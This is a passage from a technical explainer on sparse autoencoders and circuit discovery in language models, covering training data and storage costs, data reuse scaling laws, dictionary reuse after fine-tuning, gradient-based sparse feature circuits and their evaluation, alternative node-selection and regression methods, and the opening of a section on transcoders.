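| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 | 5.77 | 53.7% |

Sharing autoencoders raised the fraction of variation that the reconstructions miss by about 0.015 and made the language model's predictions slightly worse. But with a fixed budget, the alternative is to train a smaller autoencoder for each layer, which did worse. On Pythia-1B, putting the smaller autoencoders' reconstructions into the model raised its prediction loss by 8.1% on average, compared with 6.4% for the shared ones.

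Ghilardi and colleagues tested only Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, with one sparsity level and one ratio of latents to dimensions. They scored reconstruction, predictions and interpretability but did not build circuits, so it is unclear whether a dictionary shared by several layers describes each layer's computation well enough to build them.

### Storing the activations

The formula $A+LT$ applies only if researchers can reuse the activations. If they ran Pythia-1B again for each of its 16 autoencoders, the total could reach $L(A+T)$, or about $39\times10^{18}$ operations, three times the total with reuse. Storing the activations avoids the repeated runs but takes an enormous amount of disk space.

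An activation in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries and takes 8,192 bytes at two bytes per entry. Storing the activations for a billion tokens takes about 8.2 terabytes for one site in one layer. Storing the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output in all 32 layers would take about 786 terabytes.

Two groups that trained dictionaries for every layer of a model in 2024 took opposite approaches to storing activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saved all of them to disk for *Gemma Scope*, which covers Google's Gemma 2 models. At four bytes per entry, 8 billion tokens at a single site of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes). They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again. Storage also let them change the sparsity or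 retrain a dictionary without rerunning the language model. Autoencoders train quickly, so one run on the 9-billion-parameter model had to read more than a gibibyte per second. Several runs therefore shared a server that read each batch once and passed it to all of them.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) stored almost no activations on disk. The language model fills a buffer with activations, and the autoencoder trains on them in random order. When the autoencoder has used half of the buffer, the language model refills it and the software reshuffles it. This method can train an autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B on a single A100 chip, which suits university groups without large disk arrays. However, training an autoencoder of a different width at the same site requires generating the same activations again.

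### What the large projects spent

The data and computing used to train sparse autoencoders grew quickly in 2024. Marks and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M on about 2 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues trained OpenAI's largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Anthropic's largest had 34 million latents and was trained on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The OpenAI and Anthropic autoencoders each covered only one layer, so neither could supply the nodes for a circuit that runs through the whole model.

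The openly released suites use fewer latents per autoencoder so that they can cover every layer. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained 256 networks for Llama-3.1-8B, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two widths (about 32,000 and 128,000 latents). At one of the four positions, the networks are transcoders, which predict the MLP block's output from its input.

Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. They trained the narrowest, with about 16,000 latents, on 4 billion tokens each. The widest, with about a million latents, got 16 billion, and the rest got 8 billion. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents, a batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, training one autoencoder on 8 billion tokens takes about a day, but the project trained more than 2,000.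 It stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, covers Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training more than a trillion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists three sites, two widths and two sparsity levels for every layer, which makes 12 autoencoders before counting transcoders. At four depths in each model, the researchers added more settings, with up to a million latents for the residual stream. They also trained some networks that span several layers at once, for which the computation grows with the square of the number of layers if the software doesn't exploit the sparsity.

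Published suites of trained dictionaries save many users from repeating this training. Someone who studies Gemma 3 can download the dictionaries and needs computing power only for the analysis. A researcher who studies a model without a published suite has to train new dictionaries or use a method that traces circuits without them.

### Why rare features need so many tokens

An autoencoder cannot learn a feature's direction if the feature never appears in its training data. Suppose that a feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens and that the sample contains $U$ independent tokens. The probability that the sample misses the feature altogether is

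$$(1-p)^U\approx e^{-pU}.$$

A sample of 40 million tokens would miss about 67% ($e^{-0.4}$) of the features that appear on one token in 100 million. A billion tokens would almost certainly include any given one of these features, but only about ten times, which is few examples for learning its direction. Eight billion tokens would include it about 80 times.

Real text makes this worse because related tokens cluster together. A rare feature may appear 50 times on a single page and then not again for a very long time, and the autoencoder learns less from those 50 tokens than it would from 50 in different documents. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) uses the formula to motivate its experiments, but says that because of this clustering, the formula guarantees nothing about how much data is enough.

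Wider dictionaries need more data even for features of ordinary frequency. If a dictionary has $m$ latents and an average of 32 are active on each token (an L0 of 32), the average latent is active on a fraction $32/m$ of tokens. That is one token in 512 for a dictionary with 16,384 latents and one in 4,096 for a dictionary with 131,072. The wider dictionary therefore needs eight times as many tokens to give the average latent the same number of examples.

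### Reusing the same activations

Generating a smaller set of activations and going through it repeatedly takes less computing. Repetition can't add features missing from the set, but it gives the optimiser more chances to fit those that are there. Koriagin and colleagues measured how large the set has to be. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 32 on the residual stream after layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, using four widths and three training lengths (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats). For each combination they tried eight amounts of unique data, ranging from all new activations to a small set used 128 times, which made 96 runs.

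They scored each run by explained variance on a million tokens outside the training data. As the number of unique activations in the training set grew, the score rose quickly at first and then levelled off. With 16,000 latents and the shortest training, it rose from 0.580 with 1 million unique activations to 0.639 with 128 million. The table gives the smallest set they tested that came within 0.005 of the best score for the same width and training length, with the saving in storage in brackets.

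| Latents | 128 million | 640 million | 1.28 billion | Best explained variance at 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 million (16×) | 20 million (32×) | 20 million (64×) | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 16 million (8×) | 40 million (16×) | 40 million (32×) | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 80 million (16×) | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 160 million (8×) | 0.720 |

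In the longest runs, doubling the dictionary's width doubled the unique data needed. This fits the arithmetic above, because in all four cases the smallest sufficient set had an average of about 40,000 active examples per latent. For the narrowest dictionary, storage fell from 10.5 terabytes to 164 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Koriagin and colleagues summarise the results in a scaling law, a formula fitted to many runs. It converts repeated data into an equivalent amount of fresh data:

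$$N_{\text{eff}}=U\left[1+R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right],\qquad R=\frac{N}{U}-1.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of activations in training, counting repeats, and $R$ is how often each of the $U$ unique activations comes round again after its first use. The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly further repeats lose their value. It comes out at about 24 for the narrowest dictionary and about 8 for the widest. For example, 20 million activations used 64 times each are worth about 470 million fresh ones to the narrowest dictionary, although the autoencoder has processed 1.28 billion. The predicted explained variance is then

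$$E_\infty-aD^{-\alpha}-bN_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta},$$

where $D$ is the number of latents and the other symbols are fitted constants. The second term is the loss from having too few latents and the third is the loss from having too little data. The formula matched the 96 runs with a typical error of 0.005, which is as large as the tolerance used in the table. For half of the 12 combinations in the table, it recommends a set one step larger than the measurements do.

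The savings depend on the criterion. With a tolerance of 0.0025, most of the recommended sets for the 640-million runs double in size. Each setting was also run only once, so the results don't show how much the scores vary by chance. But the levelling-off seems to be general, since Koriagin and colleagues also found it in two other layers of Llama-3.1-8B, in three Qwen3 models, with TopK and JumpReLU, and in separate runs on mathematical text and Python code.

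Reusing activations removes only part of the computation, because the autoencoder still processes all $N$ activations and $T$ does not change. On the rough figures given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, generating fresh activations for a dictionary with 131,072 latents takes 16 billion operations per token, and training the autoencoder takes 6.4 billion. If the language model has to generate only an eighth of the activations, the total falls from 22.4 billion to 8.4 billion, a factor of less than three, while storage falls by a factor of eight. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure the running time.

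Explained variance is also a poor test of whether the dictionary has learned rare features. A feature that is active on one token in 100 million contributes almost nothing to the average, so the score can level off while the dictionary still lacks that feature. By the formula above, a set of 40 million activations would contain no examples of most features that rare, and training on the same set repeatedly would not add any.

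In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found a related problem: autoencoders can score well without learning stable latents. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired each autoencoder's latents one to one with the reference's, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as recovered if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. The results below are for a BatchTopK dictionary with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

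| Activations | Same partner in both pairings | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. Looser matches can pair latents that represent different things. In another pair of dictionaries, a latent for medical words was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code. More data can't be expected to bring recovery to 100%, because two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts also learn partly different latents. The experiment did not directly test the effect of repeating activations, because it used each one only once. Still, anyone who wants to build a circuit from particular latents should check that they reappear in a second dictionary, even if the first one reconstructs well.

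Training on unusual activations might catch rare features with less data. Ghosh and colleagues selected such activations by repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. This usually gave latents that were easier to explain automatically, but it favoured unusually long activation vectors and gave worse reconstructions than random sampling.

### An autoencoder trained on ten examples

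O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained autoencoders on just ten sentences and used them to find circuits in GPT-2 small. One of the tasks was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John.

Five of the ten sentences were ordinary examples of the task. The other five replaced the repeated name with a third one, so no continuation was clearly right. For each sentence, O'Neill and Bui averaged the output of every attention head over all the tokens. With 144 heads and ten sentences, this gives 1,440 vectors of 768 numbers each. The autoencoder had only 200 latents, fewer than the 768 dimensions of each vector, so it compressed the activations instead of spreading them over a wider dictionary.

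They then ran further examples through the autoencoder and replaced each head's output with the index number of its most active latent. If a head often produced numbers for the ordinary sentences that it never produced for the altered ones, they counted it as part of the circuit. The process took less than 15 seconds. On three tasks with known circuits, it picked out the right heads as well as or better than three established methods in all but one comparison. For the Mary-and-John task, it chose 40 heads. With all other heads replaced by their outputs on altered sentences, the difference between the two names' logits was 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model and 4.11 for the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

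This works with so little data because the researchers already know which behaviour they want to explain, and they write pairs of sentences that differ in it. The autoencoder has to capture one contrast that appears in half of its examples, so even a small dataset has enough examples of it. But the latents describe those sentences and not the model in general. The method also needs carefully altered sentences for every new task, and O'Neill and Bui say that the latents may be hard to interpret.

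The resulting circuit consists of whole attention heads, with no MLP blocks or latents as nodes. Averaging over the tokens also removes the information about where in the sentence a head acts. O'Neill and Bui chose the cutoff for the 40-head circuit by comparing candidates with the known answer, which they could not do for a behaviour that nobody had studied, although similar cutoffs worked best on two of the tasks. Their result shows that a tiny autoencoder can indicate which heads are involved in one behaviour, but it does not reduce the data and computing needed to train a dictionary for circuits made of latents.

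### Whether a dictionary survives fine-tuning

Developers usually train a base model on general text and then fine-tune it to follow instructions. The evidence so far suggests that researchers can mostly reuse the base model's dictionaries instead of training new ones from scratch for each fine-tuned version.

He and colleagues tested the residual-stream dictionaries they had trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on the instruction-tuned version, using about 4,000 real chat histories. Except for those for the last layer, the dictionaries worked about as well as on the base model, with about as many active latents. For example, inserting the wider dictionary's reconstruction after layer 15 raised the base model's loss by 0.162 and the tuned model's by only 0.090. They think the tuned model's loss rose less because chat is less sensitive to errors in the activations, and they do not conclude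 that the dictionary fits the tuned model better.

Loss on typical chats is a weak test of what fine-tuning has changed. If fine-tuning gave the model a new but rare feature, the old dictionary would have no latent for it, yet the average loss would hardly change. This matters for finding circuits because researchers may want to study the behaviour that fine-tuning introduced, such as refusing a harmful request.

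To get dictionaries for the tuned Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues started from the base model's dictionaries and continued training them on conversations in which the tuned models answered real users' prompts. They report that this converged faster than starting afresh and made it easy to compare the two versions of a dictionary. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every base-model dictionary in the suite has a counterpart trained this way. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* instead trained dictionaries directly on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, which it considered closer to what people use.

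Gemma 3 is a new generation of model, not a fine-tuned Gemma 2, so Google DeepMind trained a new set of dictionaries for it. This took more computing than the set for Gemma 2.

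## How trained features are turned into a circuit

Trained dictionaries show which latents are active on each token, but not which of them matter for a given behaviour or how one latent influences another. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues used gradients to determine both, first for Pythia-70M and, in the 2025 version of the paper, also for Gemma 2 2B.

### Putting the autoencoders into the model

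For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders. One covers the token embeddings, which are the vectors the model starts from, and the other 18 cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in each of the six layers. Each autoencoder has 32,768 latents. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, they used published Gemma Scope autoencoders with 16,384 latents each.

They then rewrite each activation as

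$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The right-hand side equals $\mathbf{x}$ exactly, so putting it in place of $\mathbf{x}$ leaves the model's output unchanged. But each strength $z_i$ is now a separate quantity in the computation, and researchers can change it or take gradients with respect to it. The latents become nodes of the graph, and each $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ becomes an error node. A latent is a single number, whereas an error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers that nobody can interpret.

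Marks and colleagues treat $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ as a constant when they compute the latents' gradients. If they recomputed it every time a latent changed, the change in the error would cancel the change in the reconstruction. The sum would stay the same, and every latent would get a gradient of zero. They also pass gradients straight through each autoencoder, so that nodes in earlier layers get the gradients they would have in the original model.

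### Choosing a behaviour and a metric

A circuit explains one behaviour, which researchers usually specify with pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect. They also choose a metric $m$ that turns the model's output into one number. For subject–verb agreement, one pair is "The teacher" and "The teachers", and $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". This equals the difference between the two logits, because the constant that converts logits into log probabilities cancels.

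One input in the pair is the clean input and the other is the patch input. The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model processes the clean input but $a$ takes the value it has on the patch input:

$$\text{IE}(a)=m(x_{\text{clean}}\mid a=a_{\text{patch}})-m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Measuring this exactly requires running the model separately for each node. The L0 values that Marks and colleagues report for their 19 dictionaries add up to about 1,850 active latents per token. A six-token sentence therefore has about 11,000 active latents, and testing each one on 300 pairs would take more than three million runs.

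### Estimating the effects with gradients

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(a)=\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}\!\!(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}}).$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation of the indirect effect. It multiplies the slope of the metric at the clean value by the change in the node, as if the metric were linear in the node's value. For example, if a latent falls from 2 to 0 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is −0.6. For an error node, the slope and the change are both vectors, and the estimate is their dot product. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every node at once.

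The approximation can fail when the metric isn't linear in the latent's strength. Suppose $m$ rises one for one with a latent's strength up to 0.9 and then stays flat. If the latent is at 2 on the clean input and 0 on the patch input, patching it changes $m$ by −0.9. But the slope at 2 is zero, so attribution patching gives the latent a score of zero.

Integrated gradients, a technique from 2017, averages the slope over several points between the two values:

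$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a)=\frac1N\sum_{\alpha}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\!\!(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Marks and colleagues use $N=10$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 0.9 in equal steps. In the example, the points are 0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1.8. The slope is 1 at five of them and 0 at the other five, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is −1.0, which is close to the true value.

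Integrated gradients takes more compute than attribution patching. Changing one node also changes the nodes that depend on it, so the software can process nodes together only if none depends on another. The number of passes therefore grows with both $N$ and the depth of the model. Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did much better there, so they used it for their experiments.

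Marks and colleagues then average each node's score over all the pairs. When the sentences follow one template, the same latent at two positions counts as two nodes. For ordinary text, they add up a latent's scores across positions before averaging, so each latent appears only once in the graph. If they have single inputs instead of pairs, they set $a_{\text{patch}}$ to zero. Finally, they keep every node whose average score exceeds a threshold in absolute value.

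### Scoring the edges

An edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$ should show how much $u$ affects the metric by acting directly on $d$. The estimate multiplies three quantities:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\left.\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\right|_{\text{direct}}\!\!\cdot(u_{\text{patch}}-u_{\text{clean}}).$$

If $m$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of $d$, $d$ rises by 0.4 for each unit of $u$, and $u$ falls by 2, the edge's score is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times (-2) = -0.4$.

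"Direct" means that all nodes between $u$ and $d$ keep their clean values. For instance, a latent in the residual stream after layer 2 can affect the residual stream after layer 3 directly or through layer 3's MLP block. Without this restriction, the direct edge would also include the influence that passes through the MLP block, and the graph would count that influence twice.

A second threshold removes the weak edges. Filtering the nodes first leaves far fewer edges to consider, since 11,000 active latents form about 60 million pairs but 100 nodes form only 4,950.

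### Testing the circuit

To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues ablate every node outside it by setting the node to its average value at that position in the sentence. They write $m(C)$ for the average metric that results, $m(M)$ for the metric of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the metric with every node ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

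where $M\setminus C$ is the circuit's complement, which is everything in the model except the circuit. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ ensures that a circuit gets no credit for what the model can do from the averages alone.

Suppose the metric is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.3 for the circuit alone and 0.85 for the complement alone. Faithfulness is $(3.3-0.5)/(4.0-0.5)=0.8$, so the circuit reproduces 80% of the behaviour. Completeness is $(0.85-0.5)/(4.0-0.5)=0.1$, so 10% of the behaviour remains without the circuit. The ideal scores are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Leaving backups out of the circuit, such as the backup heads in the Mary-and-John task, mainly worsens completeness.

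Both scores depend only on which nodes are in the circuit, so a wrong edge between two correct nodes would not change either score.

### The subject–verb experiments

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four types of sentence. They used pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and the model had to choose the matching verb.

| Sentence type | Example | Right and wrong verb |
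|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are, is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like, likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have, has |

Arora and colleagues followed the same set-up, using 300 pairs of each type to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. Nodes in the early layers tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words from those used to find the circuit. Marks and colleagues therefore left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, so the scores don't measure that part.

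The figures given earlier for Pythia-70M are averages over these four sentence types: about 100 nodes explained most of the performance, while explaining half of it took 1,500 neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, about 500 nodes explained most of the performance. Ablating a few nodes from these circuits eliminated the models' performance, even with all the error nodes left in place.

The circuits made of neurons were much larger. Explaining half of Gemma 2 2B's performance took about 50,000 neurons. Eliminating the performance took hundreds of neurons in the smaller model and thousands in the larger one.

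The "neurons" in this comparison were single coordinates of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at the end of each layer. None were MLP neurons, because the MLP output comes after the block's second matrix. The comparison shows that latents give much smaller circuits than coordinates with no special role in the architecture. Arora and colleagues later repeated it with actual MLP neurons.

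The error nodes also make the comparison uneven, because each one carries a whole vector while a neuron carries one number. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and the circuits could no longer reach high faithfulness with any number of latents.

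Machine learning researchers found latents easier to interpret than neurons when Marks and colleagues asked them to rate the interpretability of units from Pythia-70M on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, and randomly chosen latents averaged 52.8. The 30 neurons with the highest scores for agreement across a relative clause averaged 30.2, and the highest-scoring latents averaged 62.3. The raters often described a latent by its topic and overlooked its grammatical role, which matters for a grammatical task.

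### Reading a circuit

To see how the models handle subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues labelled every latent in one small circuit for each model. Given "The girls that the teacher sees", the model has to predict "have" even though the nearest noun, "teacher", is singular.

Both circuits predict the verb through two pathways. In one, latents in the early layers detect that "girls" is plural and feed latents that promote plural verbs in general. In the other, latents detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and attention carries information about the subject to the clause's last token, just before the verb. Gemma 2 2B also has latents that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase but switch off on a singular noun inside it. In each model, the circuit for prepositional phrases shares more than 85% of its latents with the circuit for relative clauses,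 so the models seem to treat the two constructions similarly.

These are plausible mechanisms, but the labelled circuits account for only part of the behaviour. The Pythia-70M circuit has 86 nodes and the Gemma 2 2B circuit has 223, and both have a faithfulness of only 0.21. Marks and colleagues kept them small so that they could label every node by hand. A circuit that explains most of the behaviour can have far more nodes than a person has time to read.

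### Finding thousands of circuits automatically

Writing pairs of sentences requires knowing in advance which behaviour to study. Marks and colleagues also built a pipeline that finds behaviours automatically from ordinary text, using Pythia-70M and The Pile, a large text collection.

1. Keep the tokens that the model predicts correctly and confidently. The cutoff is a loss of 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the experiment, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% or 74%.
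2. Drop the tokens that the model could have predicted by copying a two-token sequence from earlier in the text.
3. Describe each remaining example by a vector of information from inside the model, such as the latents' strengths, their attribution scores, or the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights.
4. Group examples with similar vectors. The largest run grouped 100,000 examples, after compressing each gradient to 30,000 numbers.
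5. Find a circuit for each group, using the loss on the correct next token as the metric and zero as the patch value.

This produced thousands of circuits. In one group of examples, the model continues numbered lists, such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3". The circuit combines latents that copy the number after an earlier "Step" with latents that raise a number by one. In another group, the next token is "to", as in "asked us to". These examples look alike, but their circuit contains two separate mechanisms, one that promotes "to" straight after words such as "excited" and one that promotes it after the object of a verb.

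Marks and colleagues examined only some of these circuits and published most of them without labels. They call evaluating the groups and their circuits an important open problem. The pipeline shows that the method can run without hand-written data, but not that its explanations of thousands of behaviours are correct.

### How the choices shape the circuit

The formula gives a score of zero to any latent that has the same value on both inputs, however much the model relies on it. For example, a latent that detects that a verb should come next would be equally active after "The teacher" and "The teachers", so it would not enter the circuit. The faithfulness test would not reveal the omission, because ablation with the average leaves such a latent at its usual value. A circuit found from pairs therefore explains why the model predicts one verb form rather than the other, but not why it predicts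 a verb at all. Replacing latents with zero would bring this latent into the circuit, but zero is a cruder replacement than the average.

Marks and colleagues set the threshold by hand for each task to keep the number of nodes they had to label manageable. For Gemma 2 2B, they used 0.073 for agreement across a relative clause and 0.5 for agreement across a prepositional phrase, which left only one node before layer 13. Some of the high-scoring latents in this model respond mainly to the marker that opens every text. Marks and colleagues could not interpret them and left them unlabelled.

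Scoring each node separately is unreliable when nodes are redundant. Suppose two latents both encode that the subject is plural, and the model needs only one of them. Changing either one alone has no effect, so both score zero and the threshold removes both, leaving the circuit without information the model needs. Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report on a different way of selecting nodes.

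They also point out that error nodes make worse autoencoders look better. A worse autoencoder leaves more information in its error node, which still counts as one node, so the circuit needs fewer nodes to reach the same faithfulness. In the extreme case, an autoencoder that reconstructed nothing would give a perfectly faithful circuit made of a few error nodes and no latents. A small node count is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much the circuit's faithfulness depends on error nodes.

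### A negative replication on GPT-2 small

A small team replicated the gradient method on GPT-2 small and concluded that the resulting circuits did not explain what the model was doing. Working with one prompt at a time, they scored each latent by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss, kept the highest-scoring latents at each place in the model, and computed the edges between them. They then looked at which tokens the top latent promoted for each of five prompts.

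| Prompt | Most likely next token | What the top latent promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

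The team counted the parenthesis and "question" latents as correct and the other three as failures, although the surname latent was arguably close to correct. They then traced each of the two correct latents back to the three latents that influenced it most. In both cases, two of the three had no clear meaning, and the third was the same latent for casual exclamations. The team argued that if the last node before the output does not make sense, nothing further back can explain the output. They suspected that separate dictionaries for each place in the model are too local, and that networks spanning several layers would be needed.

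Five prompts on one small model are weak evidence against the method in general. The team also used the plain gradient, and they did not pair their prompts with contrasting ones to cancel out latents unrelated to the choice of token. But faithfulness does not measure what they complained about, which is that a set of latents can reproduce the model's behaviour without helping anyone understand it.

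### Fewer autoencoders in a larger model

Marks and colleagues use three autoencoders per layer, so a model with 80 layers would need 240. Caples and colleagues tried using only four in Gemma 9B, placed about ten layers apart in the residual stream. They looked for the smallest set of latents at these four places that preserves the behaviour being studied, because everything later layers receive from earlier ones passes through the residual stream.

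They also replaced the threshold with a learned mask, which has a switch for each latent. The switches start as continuous values so that gradients can adjust them all together, then gradually become fully on or off. Training favors masks that match the full model's logit difference and switch on few latents. Because training evaluates the latents jointly, the mask can keep one of two interchangeable latents where separate scores would drop both. They left out the error nodes because, with only four autoencoders, the reconstruction errors did not build up enough to ruin the model's performance.

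Caples and colleagues compared the mask with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement, the Mary-and-John task and two tasks about the output of Python code. The mask gave more faithful circuits with fewer latents on every task. The gap was small for subject–verb agreement but large for code that looks up a name in a dictionary of ages, where integrated gradients never reached 50% faithfulness. One of the masked circuits reached 95% with fewer than 20 latents.

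A mask trained to reproduce the behaviour might pick latents that can do the task but that the model does not normally use. This was tested on a 55-latent circuit for subject–verb agreement by ablating random sets of 14 of its latents from both the circuit and the full model. Performance fell by similar amounts in both, which suggests that the model does rely on these latents. Integrated gradients was sometimes slightly better than the mask on completeness.

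The circuit for the Python task also led to a correct prediction, that the model would make mistakes when a name appeared in the dictionary only as a value. If the code looks up a name that isn't a key in the dictionary, Python prints an error message that begins with "Traceback". But the circuit relied heavily on latents that detect repeated tokens, whether or not the repeated token is a key. Caples and colleagues therefore tested a dictionary in which the name appeared only as a value. The right answer was still "Traceback", but the model gave it a probability of 8% and gave 66% to "1", the first digit of an age.

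These savings come from leaving out most of the graph. With ten layers between one autoencoder and the next, the circuit shows which information is present at four points but not where or how the model computes it. With only a single autoencoder at the last layer, the latents could reproduce the output but show none of the steps before it. The approach also works poorly for some tasks. In the Mary-and-John task, every possible name needs its own latent at all four points, even if the layers in between only pass the name along.

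### Regression in place of interventions

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid gradients through the language model altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on each text, records the latents and then looks for edges by regression. If $Z_i$ holds the strengths of all latents at one place over many texts, and $Z_j$ holds those at a later place, the method finds the matrix $A$ that minimises

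$$\lVert Z_j-A^{\top}Z_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures how well the earlier latents predict the later ones. The second is the same L1 penalty that early autoencoders used, and it pushes most entries of $A$ to zero. Each nonzero entry is an edge, and edges can only run from earlier layers to later ones because the model computes its layers in order. For GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents per layer, $A$ has about 1.07 billion entries for each pair of neighbouring layers.

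Yin and colleagues tested the regression on transformers whose true circuits are known, using the models' own components as nodes. Over 17 cases, its graphs had an average of 3.16 wrong or missing edges, compared with 2.98 for a method based on integrated gradients. The regression was faster, taking 16 seconds per case compared with 49. But three mistakes is a lot when 12 of the 16 synthetic circuits have only two or three edges. On average across the synthetic cases, the regression found 40% of the true edges and integrated gradients found 49%.

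The time savings looked larger with latents. Yin and colleagues used the latents of Gemma 2 9B to find and remove gender information in a classifier that predicts people's professions. This took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues designed for this purpose. However, the regression linked only one layer's latents to the classifier's output, so the result does not show how long it would take to find a circuit through the whole model.

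Regression can also produce edges that reflect correlation rather than influence. In a study of GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences from linguistics publications, Yin and colleagues traced latents for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12. They also found an edge from a latent for hunger and thirst to a "-self" latent, which they attribute to the two occurring together in sentences such as "He said that himself was hungry".

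Ablating latents in the language model gave faithfulness and completeness scores similar to those of circuits found with gradients. Yin and colleagues also tested the edges, by deleting entries from the regression's equations. This shows which edges the regression's predictions depend on, but testing whether the language model uses an edge still requires intervening on the model itself.

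## Transcoders: sparse networks that imitate a layer's computation

Marks and colleagues computed their edges using gradients through the language model's MLP blocks. Autoencoders can describe the activations before and after a block, but a latent before the block still affects a latent after it through all of the block's neurons. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the block and takes its place, so researchers can read one latent's influence on another largely from the weights.

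### The dense block between two latents

Suppose a latent before the block raises the inputs of two neurons. The first neuron promotes a later latent and the second suppresses it equally strongly. If the rest of the text keeps only the first neuron above zero, the earlier latent promotes the later one. If only the second neuron is above zero, the earlier latent suppresses the later one. If both are above zero, the effects cancel. A real latent usually affects very many neurons, so its connection to a later latent can change with every input.

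*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a latent for Polish surnames. Patching it on one text may show that it switches on a certain latent after the block, but not whether English surnames would switch on the same latent, or whether a Polish surname would fail to do so in another text. Averaging over many texts gives a more general result but hides how much the connection matters in any one of them.

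### Predicting the block's output from its input

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder and differs only in its task. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the input to an MLP block and $\mathbf{y}$ is the block's output, the two losses are

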